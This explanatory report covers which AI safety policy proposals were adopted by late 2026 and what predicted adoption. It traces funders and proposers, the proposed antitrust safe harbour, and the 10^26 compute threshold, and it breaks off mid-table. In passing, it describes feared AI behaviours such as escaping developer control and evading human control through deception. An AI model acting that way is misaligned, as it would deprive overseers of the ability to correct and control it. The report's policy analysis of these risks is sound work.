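# Which AI safety policy proposals were adopted, and what predicted it

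## Who made the proposals, and who could adopt them

AI safety policy proposals are measures that researchers and advocates have urged governments and AI companies to take to lower the chance of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Most date from 2023 or later, after ChatGPT had brought the technology to legislators' attention. They range from a duty to publish safety plans to a halt on training larger models. By December 2026, some of these measures were law in the European Union and three US states, some existed only as company promises, and others had not been taken up at all. A proposal counts as adopted once an institution takes it up, whether or not it makes AI safer.

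People who work on such measures often call their field advanced AI governance. Nobody has a full count of their proposals. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review hosted by the Institute for Law & AI, covers at best about 70% of the research on many of the field's questions, by its author's estimate, and much of the important work is never made public.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was when it came out in 2025. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with 24 authors, used the term for highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" matters because many safety duties have to begin before anyone knows what a new model can do. The definition leaves out narrow systems, even dangerous ones, such as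 a drug-discovery program that produced more than 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers set it to look for poisons. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their wording was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

Legislators have mostly used training compute instead. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it, regardless of how fast they were performed. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The best-known threshold is 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach it, and 10,000 such chips running continuously at that speed would take just under four months. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above that threshold, including GPT-4.5, according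 to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

A safety framework is a developer's written policy for identifying and limiting severe risks from its models. Typically, if tests show that a model has reached a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example. Some US state bills call much the same document a "safety and security protocol".

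Those tests are called evaluations. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguished between what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can find flaws in a company's software and break in through them. Shevlane and colleagues wanted the results to inform decisions about whether to continue training a model, whether to release it and how tightly to guard it.

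A developer can evaluate its own models, and Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could replace this because in-house researchers know a model best and have the deepest access to it. An independent auditor can also test the model or check whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in 2026, requires an outside check for large developers.

Licensing goes further than any of these. Under a licensing rule, nobody may train or release a model without a government's permission, just as a company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it. Ordinary enforcement penalises a company after it has broken a rule, whereas licensing lets the regulator decide beforehand whether the company may proceed. Anderljung and colleagues listed licensing as an option, citing drugs, air travel, power generation and banking as precedents, but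 thought it warranted only for the highest-risk activities.

### The proposers and their funders

A few organisations were behind many of the proposals. One is the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute based in London that started about ten years ago. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost double its 2024 spending, and had 40 full-time staff by the end of the year, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Much of its research is directly useful for drafting rules. One project forecast how many models would exceed various compute thresholds through 2028, and another worked out how third parties could check a company's compliance with its safety framework. GovAI also trains people. It took about 80 fellows in 2025, from 18,000 applications, and some of them have already moved on to Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, the government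 body that tests advanced models.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies what advanced AI agents can do and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, and became METR in December 2023. In September of that year, it had set out the basic components of what it called Responsible Scaling Policies, and it says many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts significant free use of the companies' models. Its funders include the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. That office oversees the EU's rules for the largest models.

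The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit behind *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, includes advocacy for safety standards in its mission, along with research and training. It wrote a short public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has worked directly on legislation. According to a California State Senate announcement, it was one of three sponsors of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, along with Encode Justice and Economic Security California. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that backs it and often helps draft it, while a legislator carries it through the chamber.

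The Future of Life Institute has more money than GovAI and campaigns more. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* gives audited spending of $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities and $5.8 million for media and outreach. The institute owes most of its independence to a single 2021 gift from the cryptocurrency programmer Vitalik Buterin, which still serves partly as an endowment. It refuses money from AI companies and governments. Future of Life Institute's *Frequently asked questions* lists offices in California, Brussels, London and Washington, each near a legislature that has considered AI rules.

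One large funder, Open Philanthropy, has supported much of this work. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and it mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has directed more than $4 billion on their behalf, to causes that include malaria vaccines and farm animals, and has funded AI safety work since 2015. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field at $168 million. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists GovAI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, among the early recipients. Two smaller funders, Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have supported both GovAI and METR.

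AI companies also employ their own governance staff. Sometimes a company makes a proposal in its own name. OpenAI publicly argued for licensing in 2023, and in 2025 Anthropic offered legislators a model transparency law for the largest developers. More often, company staff write with outsiders. *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, including people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as academics, think-tank researchers and two lawyers from a large Washington firm. It carries a disclaimer that authorship does not imply endorsement by anyone's employer. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* had 21 authors, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Seven people co-wrote both papers.

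Some people have crossed the same lines during their careers. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI when both papers came out, and by November 2025 was the British prime minister's adviser on AI and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. Markus Anderljung of GovAI served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code for general-purpose AI. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He was later a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, where he wrote about voluntary safety commitments, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president, and her brother Dario, the chief executive, is Karnofsky's former roommate, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president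 Daniela Amodei’s husband*.

The overlap between those who propose policies and those who can adopt them has ordinary causes. Only a few firms can afford to build frontier models, so their employees hold much of the first-hand knowledge. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, describes expertise inside key institutions, especially government bodies, as "uncomfortably scarce". The field is also young and small, and a few donors paid for much of its growth. CSIS found that many of the same academics, companies and advocacy groups worked on both the European code and the US state bills, in some cases with money from the same philanthropies. As a result, when a company adopts a proposal from researchers, its own staff may have helped write it.

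### Four places of adoption

Institutions can adopt a proposal through statute, executive action, company policy or a voluntary accord. These routes differ in how much initial agreement they need and how easy they are to reverse.

A statute needs the most agreement. In a US state, both chambers of the legislature must normally pass a bill, and the governor can then sign or veto it. The text can change at every stage, sometimes very late. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, and the final version differs in several ways from the bill first introduced. A statute stays in force until the legislature repeals or amends it or a court strikes it down. Congress can also pre-empt state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. In 2025 it discussed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and then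 dropped it. President Donald Trump cannot repeal a state law by order, so the executive order he signed that December set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

The EU AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without national legislation. It covers far more than frontier models, banning certain uses of AI outright and setting rules for others in areas such as education and critical infrastructure. Companies that provide the largest general-purpose models must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act describes these duties only broadly, and a separate, voluntary Code of Practice gives the detail. Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. A company that declines has the same duties and must demonstrate compliance by other means.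 The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree on any amendment to the Act.

Executive action is quicker because a US president can sign an order without a vote in Congress. But the order mainly directs federal agencies, and it can bind private companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, gave agencies dozens of instructions and used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the largest models report to the government. Its threshold for those reports, 10^26 operations, is still the reference point for most US state bills. Trump revoked the order, also without a vote in Congress, on the first day of his second term, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

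The executive order that Trump's administration issued in June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement through which companies can give the government access to their models before release. Meanwhile, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

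A company can adopt a safety policy without outside consent. Managers write a safety framework, and the leadership approves it and can rewrite it the following year. New ideas are therefore easiest to try in company policy, but also easiest to drop, unless a law requires the company to follow what it has published.

In a voluntary accord, several companies make the same promise in public, usually at a government's invitation. The main example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies first signed around an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 and which has 20 signatories by CSIS's count. Such an accord carries no fines, and a signatory can fall short of it without anyone having to repeal it. CSIS cites an outside tracker that graded Anthropic B− on the Seoul promises and the other leading developers C or worse.

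### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

For laws, the dates below are those of enactment or signature, which can come months or years before the duties take effect.

| Date | Event | Place |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Executive action |
| May 2024 | AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul | Voluntary accord |
| June 2024 | The EU enacts the AI Act | Statute |
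| September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047 | Statute (failed) |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Executive action (undone) |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary code under a statute |
| September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs California's SB 53 | Statute |
| December 2025 | Governor Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act | Statute |
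| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos, a model able to find thousands of software flaws on its own | Company decision |
| July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 | Statute |
| September 2026 | White House accord on frontier AI | Voluntary accord |
| Late 2026 | Members of Congress put forward three federal bills on frontier AI, one of them still a discussion draft | Statute (pending) |

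## Fixing the list of proposals and grading adoption

Tracing today's laws back to their origins would make the AI safety field look far too successful, though it is the easiest way to find out which proposals succeeded. Someone had probably urged most of the duties in California's SB 53 before the legislature passed it, so nearly every measure examined would count as a win. This method would miss the proposals that no institution adopted, and without them nobody can tell why the others succeeded. For example, expert support might look important if ten adopted measures all had it, but not if ten rejected measures had it too.

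The list therefore has to come from documents written before anyone could know the outcomes. Three documents from April and May 2023 meet that condition for US law, since they came out months before President Biden's executive order.

### Three lists from spring 2023

The main one is Luke Muehlhauser's *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023). Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy and was also an unpaid member of Anthropic's board. Many people had been asking him for policy ideas, and he offered these, in no particular order:

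1. Control exports of frontier models themselves, and restrict some online access to them, because outsiders can use a large model's answers to train a smaller one.
2. Require security features on advanced chips, so that authorities can check compliance, limit what a chip does or shut it down remotely.
3. Track advanced chips, and require a licence to assemble large clusters of them.
4. Track the development of frontier models, and require a licence for it.
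5. Require strong information security around frontier models, including during training.
6. Require safety testing of frontier models, some of it by an independent auditor.
7. Fund selected research on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations.
8. Fund research on defensive information security.
9. Create a narrow antitrust safe harbour for companies that cooperate on safety and security.
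10. Require reports of certain incidents and close calls, many of them in confidence to a regulator.
11. Clarify developers' liability for concrete harms, including harms from negligent security.
12. Create ways to shut down large computing clusters and training runs quickly, such as a power switch that is not connected to any network.

Muehlhauser presented the ideas as his own guesses about what would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, and he did not speak for Open Philanthropy or Anthropic. He thought that none of them had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might do more harm than good. None was original to him, and as far as he knew, none was detailed enough to implement immediately. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the ideas that same month in *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), which provides an outside copy to check against later edits.

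Muehlhauser mostly chose ideas for their expected benefit and not for their chances in Congress, which makes the list useful for measuring adoption. He made at least one exception, leaving out new international agreements because he had not seen one he expected to be both feasible and effective. He also left out export controls on chips, which the US had already imposed in October 2022, and laws whose only benefit would be to slow AI down. A tally of the twelve will therefore show little about the adoption of treaties or pauses.

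Several proposals also combine a mild measure with a stricter one. A government can track frontier models without licensing them, or require testing without requiring an outside auditor. It makes sense to score each measure separately, since otherwise partial adoption will be counted as either full adoption or none.

The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) had come out five days earlier. The institute had just called for a pause of at least six months on the riskiest AI experiments, and the brief set out what governments could do whether or not companies agreed to stop. It has seven recommendations:

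- outside audits and certification before a powerful system goes into use
- a risk assessment before anyone gets access to large amounts of computing power
- national AI agencies, which would also make sure that someone keeps records of safety incidents
- liability for harm
- digital watermarks inside models, to help trace leaks
- more public money for safety research
- standards for identifying AI-generated content

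The brief doesn't cover antitrust. The two lists otherwise overlap a good deal, but they often contain versions of the same measure that differ in strength. Muehlhauser wanted clearer liability law, while the institute wanted developers of general-purpose systems to be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A statute that only clarified the law would fulfill Muehlhauser's proposal but fall short of the institute's, so anyone who calls a law "watered down" has to specify which proposal it is weaker than.

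Both lists address governments. The fullest early list of what companies should do themselves is a survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). In it, AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Seven researchers at GovAI invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents rated 50 statements about what the companies should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The researchers had taken the statements from existing company practice, announced plans, published proposals and conversations with experts.

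| Practice | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 |
| Run dangerous-capability evaluations | 1.9 |
| Commission outside audits of models | 1.8 |
| Report safety incidents | 1.7 |
| Pause development if a model proves dangerous enough | 1.6 |
| Register large training runs with a government | 1.1 |
| Notify a government before deployment | 0.9 |
| Notify other AI companies before deployment | 0.4 |

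On average, 85.2% of the experts agreed with a given practice, and the figure was 98% for both outside audits and dangerous-capability evaluations. Notifying other companies was the only practice without majority support. Respondents from AI companies rated the practices higher overall (1.54) than those from academia (1.16) or civil society (1.36), but they gave government notification only 0.5.

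Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had raised the scores. People can easily agree that companies should commission audits when nobody has specified who audits, when, or what happens after a bad result. The researchers also admitted that they had probably favoured experts they already knew. Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky both responded, so the survey is not an independent check on Muehlhauser's list. The main problem for predicting adoption is that the scores vary so little. Experts backed 49 of the 50 practices, so their backing can hardly explain why some became law and others did not.

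### Force, fidelity and durability

"Adopted" can mean many things, so each measure gets a three-part grade. Force is whether the measure has no standing, is voluntary, is binding but does not yet apply, or is binding and applies now. Fidelity is how much of the originally proposed duty remains in the adopted text. Durability is whether the measure was still in place in December 2026.

Readers could disagree about whether Muehlhauser's fourth idea, tracking and licensing the development of frontier models, was adopted. A lenient reader would count the reporting duty in Biden's 2023 order as adoption, because it bound companies and gave the government some of the visibility that Muehlhauser wanted. A strict reader would count it as a failure, because the duty was to report training runs, not to get permission for them, and Trump revoked the order. The strict reader might also want evidence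 that a company had filed a report before agreeing that the duty ever applied.

Both readers have the facts right, but they are reducing three answers to one yes or no. The three-part grade would be binding force, partial fidelity (tracking without a licence) and no durability, and people can then weigh those results by what they care about.

### How to tell descent from resemblance

A law can resemble a proposal without having been influenced by it. Muehlhauser's ideas were not original, so his list is best read as a record of what people in the field wanted when he wrote it. The field's work can influence a measure even if no legislator saw the list. Four kinds of evidence help show whether it did.

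Dates can show that a policy did not come from a particular proposal. The Future of Life Institute suggested basing its audit scheme on checks that the draft EU AI Act already required for "high-risk" systems before they went on the market, so its brief was not the source of those checks. Similarly, OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before Schuett and colleagues asked anyone whether companies should run such tests.

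Shared wording or numbers are better evidence, especially if the shared detail is arbitrary. Two people who worry about AI might both suggest testing it, but they are much less likely to independently choose a threshold of 10^26 operations.

People can also carry a measure from a paper into a bill or rule. Someone who drafted the proposal may have advised the bill's sponsor, testified at a hearing or joined the agency that wrote the rule.

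Finally, an older source might explain the measure just as well as the AI safety proposal does. Muehlhauser himself compared incident reporting to the rules in aviation and the rules on data breaches. Employment law protected whistleblowers long before anyone proposed such protection for AI companies (the survey's 50 practices didn't include it, but a respondent suggested adding it). A legislator could have copied either measure from these older rules without any influence from AI safety researchers. Grading adoption therefore requires checking whether the adopted text contains anything that the older law would not have supplied.

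### A worked case: the antitrust safe harbour

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as price-fixing, and judge others by their overall effect on competition. Cooperation on safety can come close to breaking the law, because two companies that agree to hold back a dangerous model are also agreeing to limit supply. A safe harbour protects defined conduct from antitrust charges.

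Muehlhauser asked for a narrow antitrust safe harbour in April 2023. The following month, participants in a workshop that Schuett and colleagues ran alongside their survey named antitrust as one obstacle to spreading good practice. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that antitrust risk might deter companies even from clearly beneficial cooperation. By May 2026, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank outside the AI safety field, was also asking regulators for safe harbours.

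That July, one senator and one representative from each party introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance about listed AI risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit a model's training or release if they first notified the Justice Department in writing. The listed risks include theft by China and three other countries, help with making weapons, loss of human control and dangerous self-improvement by AI. A company claiming protection would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety reasons. The government could still ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

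As written, this is quite faithful to Muehlhauser's idea, which stressed careful scoping. It is harder to judge whether it descends from the field's proposals. The timing is consistent with that, but the wording comes largely from elsewhere. The U.S. Senate text takes its definition of antitrust law from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which also contains the text's central formula, that the protected conduct "shall not be considered a violation".

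Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) describes the precedent from cybersecurity. Companies had been reluctant to warn each other about cyberattacks because they feared breaking antitrust law. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce that law, announced that such sharing was generally fine. Enough doubt remained that Congress passed a law on the matter 20 months later.

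The sponsors' account also points to cybersecurity. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, describes the bill as closely following the 2015 law. It opens with "distillation", in which foreign companies train their models on the answers of American ones. Senator Jim Banks, the Republican sponsor, talked about Communist China.

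But the people involved suggest a link to AI safety. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute all endorsed the bill, along with Google and a software trade association. The Just Security article was written by people who had drafted their own proposal in 2025 through the Law Reform Institute, which then advised the sponsors' offices. Some of the bill's contents would also be hard to get from a cybersecurity law. The 2015 act protects sharing and assistance, but it doesn't address rivals jointly delaying a product, or AI that improves itself or escapes oversight. The bill most likely took its legal form from cybersecurity law and part of its substance from the AI safety field. The two sources overlap, since a Lawfare article that warned about companies cutting corners on safety also suggested the cybersecurity exemption as a model.

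The bill formally stalled after its introduction on 23 July, the only action listed on AIP's legislative tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). Supporters had another route through the annual defence bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year, before later negotiations.

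On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and asking the government for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with the proposals that day, and OpenAI's Sam Altman added that the work need not wait for an exemption. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, alleging that the leaders had in effect agreed to give customers slower progress for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). The plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for an exemption.

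Politicians objected to an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one for such powerful companies. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and antitrust relief, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Critics of corporate power also objected. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) appeared under a summary that called the request "a ruse".

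A measure that had sponsors from both parties in July met strong hostility in the autumn, even though the July bill already covered coordinated delay. The framing may explain the change, since a defence against Chinese theft is easier to sell than a truce between rivals. The companies may also have been asking for more by then, as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes them seeking a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. A single case is not enough to tell which explanation matters more.

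Most of the antitrust specialists whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed in November also opposed a formal exemption (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026), and many of those wanted guidance from the agencies instead. The Chamber did not say how many people responded, so the results are closer to a set of expert opinions than to a poll. One respondent pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

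The case against relying on guidance is that it binds too few people. Just Security pointed out that a statement from federal agencies does not stop private plaintiffs or claims under state law, and that formal agency opinions often take months. The September lawsuit is such a private claim. The July bill might not have helped the companies much either, because it protects an agreed delay only if they notify the Justice Department beforehand.

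So the safe harbour's force is "none". The pending bill has high fidelity, but durability can't be graded because no measure has been adopted. If the agencies do issue guidance, the lenient and strict readers will disagree again. A lenient reader would note that Muehlhauser asked only for cooperation to be "more clearly allowed under antitrust rules", which guidance could achieve. A strict reader would reply that a company's lawyers could still worry about another subscriber suing.

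## Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is easier to trace than an antitrust exemption because it contains a number. The figure 10^26 operations appears in a research paper, a presidential order and several state laws.

### The case for counting operations

If a rule applies before anyone knows what a model can do, developers need a way to check in advance whether it covers their model. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a legal definition could be based on the data, algorithms and training compute that go into a model rather than on its capabilities. Compute is the easiest of these inputs to measure. Developers plan it carefully in advance, if only because of the cost, and models trained with more of it tend to have broader and deeper capabilities. A company that can afford enough compute to cross a high threshold can probably also afford to comply with the rules.

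Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, added that a compute threshold is hard to dodge. A developer who uses less compute to stay under it will usually end up with a weaker model, and a cloud provider can confirm the total without learning any trade secrets. The burden also falls on very few firms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimated that five to ten American companies were building frontier systems. But Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use compute only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, and then to test those models to decide what safeguards they need.

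AI safety researchers did not have to persuade the White House that compute mattered, though they could still supply a figure for the threshold. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan, an AI adviser in Biden's White House, recalled that research on scaling laws had convinced him by 2020 that computing power was central. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Buchanan and a small group of colleagues then spent 2021 and 2022 getting export controls on chips into place.

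### From an appendix to an executive order

Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 FLOP only as an example, in an appendix. They said they had no "definite recommendation", but that one simple approach would be to cover any foundation model above some such amount of computing power. They also suggested exempting everything below that figure, so that universities and small developers would know that the rules did not apply to them. They estimated that a training run of that size would cost close to $100 million or more.

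Less than four months later, the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set 10^26 operations as the threshold for a reporting requirement. The order does not explain who chose the number or why, but other wording in it points to the paper. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" partly by three examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-experts design and make weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Anderljung and colleagues had listed the same three in the same sequence, with an additional example, about disinformation, in second place. Their last example was evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation".

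The paper was also prominent. In the month Biden signed the order, CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* called it the main existing paper proposing frontier AI regulation. Buchanan's list of White House colleagues who shared the conviction about compute includes a Teddy Collins, very probably the Tantum Collins listed as an author of the paper with a Harvard affiliation. This makes it unlikely that the figure originated outside the AI safety field and its close contacts. It doesn't prove that a drafter took the figure from the appendix, since the order and the paper could both have drawn on the same earlier conversations. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* called the threshold arbitrary and described the order as a triumph for people who thought AI might threaten humanity's existence within a decade.

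The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. A company had to disclose:

- any training under way or planned, and how it protected that training from attackers
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and how they were kept secure
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done about them

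For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Commerce was supposed to replace these provisional figures and then update their replacements regularly.

Companies also had to report large computing clusters, which the order defined by speed (10^20 operations per second) rather than total operations. People often confuse the two measures. CSIS wrongly expands FLOPs as "floating-point operations per second" when it describes the training thresholds in state bills. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* likewise gives the threshold as 100 septillion (10^26) calculations per second. That is a million times faster than a cluster running at 10^20 operations per second, which would need just under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

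### Europe's lower line

When Biden signed the order, the European Parliament and the member states were in the last weeks of negotiating the AI Act. On 28 November, Spain, which held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, circulated a compromise text on behalf of the member states. This draft, annexed to the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), also set the threshold at 10^26. Any general-purpose model above it would be presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and would face extra duties. The draft's definition of a floating-point operation matches the American order's word for word, including the phrase "integer exponent of a fixed base". The shared wording is better evidence of copying than the shared number, because a committee could choose a round number independently but would be unlikely to reproduce a whole technical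 sentence.

By 7 December, nine days later, the figure was ten times lower. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a Euractiv report that the negotiators had provisionally agreed to treat models above 10^25 operations as "systemic". Kutterer wrote in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that the figures under discussion had ranged from 10^21 to 10^26. According to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe's co-legislators are pulling out*, the deal on foundation models was close to a proposal from the European Commission, which had sought a compromise between Spain's stricter rules for high-impact models and the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy preferred. The Commission is therefore a plausible source of the lower number, but none of these accounts identifies who lowered it.

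The origin of the general approach is clearer. Kutterer credited GovAI with suggesting that regulators use compute to regulate capable models, and cited the July 2023 paper for the idea of an exact threshold.

Some people, including the law professor Philipp Hacker, thought that even 10^25 was too high. Hacker (2023) wrote the day after the negotiations ended that he knew of only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini, and perhaps one or two other models above that threshold.

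### Which models cross the lines

A simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It then needs about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust itself. A model with 10^12 parameters and 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens therefore takes

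6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations.

This is nine times the European threshold and 10% below the American one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared Biden's order with the EU rules in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) and wrote that a developer above the relevant threshold would "spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies". The developer in this example would have faced that only in Europe, but training on about 1.7 trillion more tokens would have brought it to the American threshold too.

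The formula works well on real models. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same figure Epoch AI lists.

For most models, outsiders lack these inputs and have to guess. Epoch AI often infers compute from a model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its list, which runs to mid-2025, contains 33 models above 10^25 operations and 22 more that might be. Only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26. The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, but the May 2026 count that CSIS cited included it among three models above 10^26 because the estimate had changed. A regulator can ask the developer for the real number, but the public usually can't tell which models a law covers.

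Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, it takes roughly 20 months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the European and American thresholds. The actual interval was similar, at 23 months. GPT-4, which exceeded the European threshold, came out in March 2023, and Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to exceed the American one, followed in February 2025.

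Both thresholds should cover many more models if this growth continues. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario) and more than 200 by 2030. Three models above 10^26 were known in May 2026, which was well behind even the conservative scenario, although companies' secrecy about training may explain part of the shortfall.

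### From expensive models to large companies

American states kept the order's compute threshold but added financial tests. California's SB 1047 covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Anderljung and colleagues had also estimated that such a run would cost about $100 million, but the figure is so round that the match could be a coincidence. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, defended the compute threshold in a letter to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed the bill. He called the threshold "a clear way to exclude" models that current evidence showed could not cause critical harm.

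After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener returned with SB 53. It defines a frontier model in the order's own words, as one trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". But it applies the money test to the company and not to the model, which produces two categories:

- A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained a model above the line, or has started to train one.
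- A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish basic information when it releases a new frontier model, but only a large one must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. A start-up with a model of 2 × 10^26 operations and $50 million in sales would have to publish the basic information but would not need a framework. A company with $10 billion in sales that trained only smaller models would have neither duty.

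New York ended up with the same test. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set a threshold of $100 million in compute spending by a developer. The final version instead uses revenue above $500 million.

| Text | Compute line | Other test |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | 10^26, as an example | None |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological models) | None |
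| Council draft of the AI Act, November 2023 | 10^26 | A model could also qualify with 10,000 business users |
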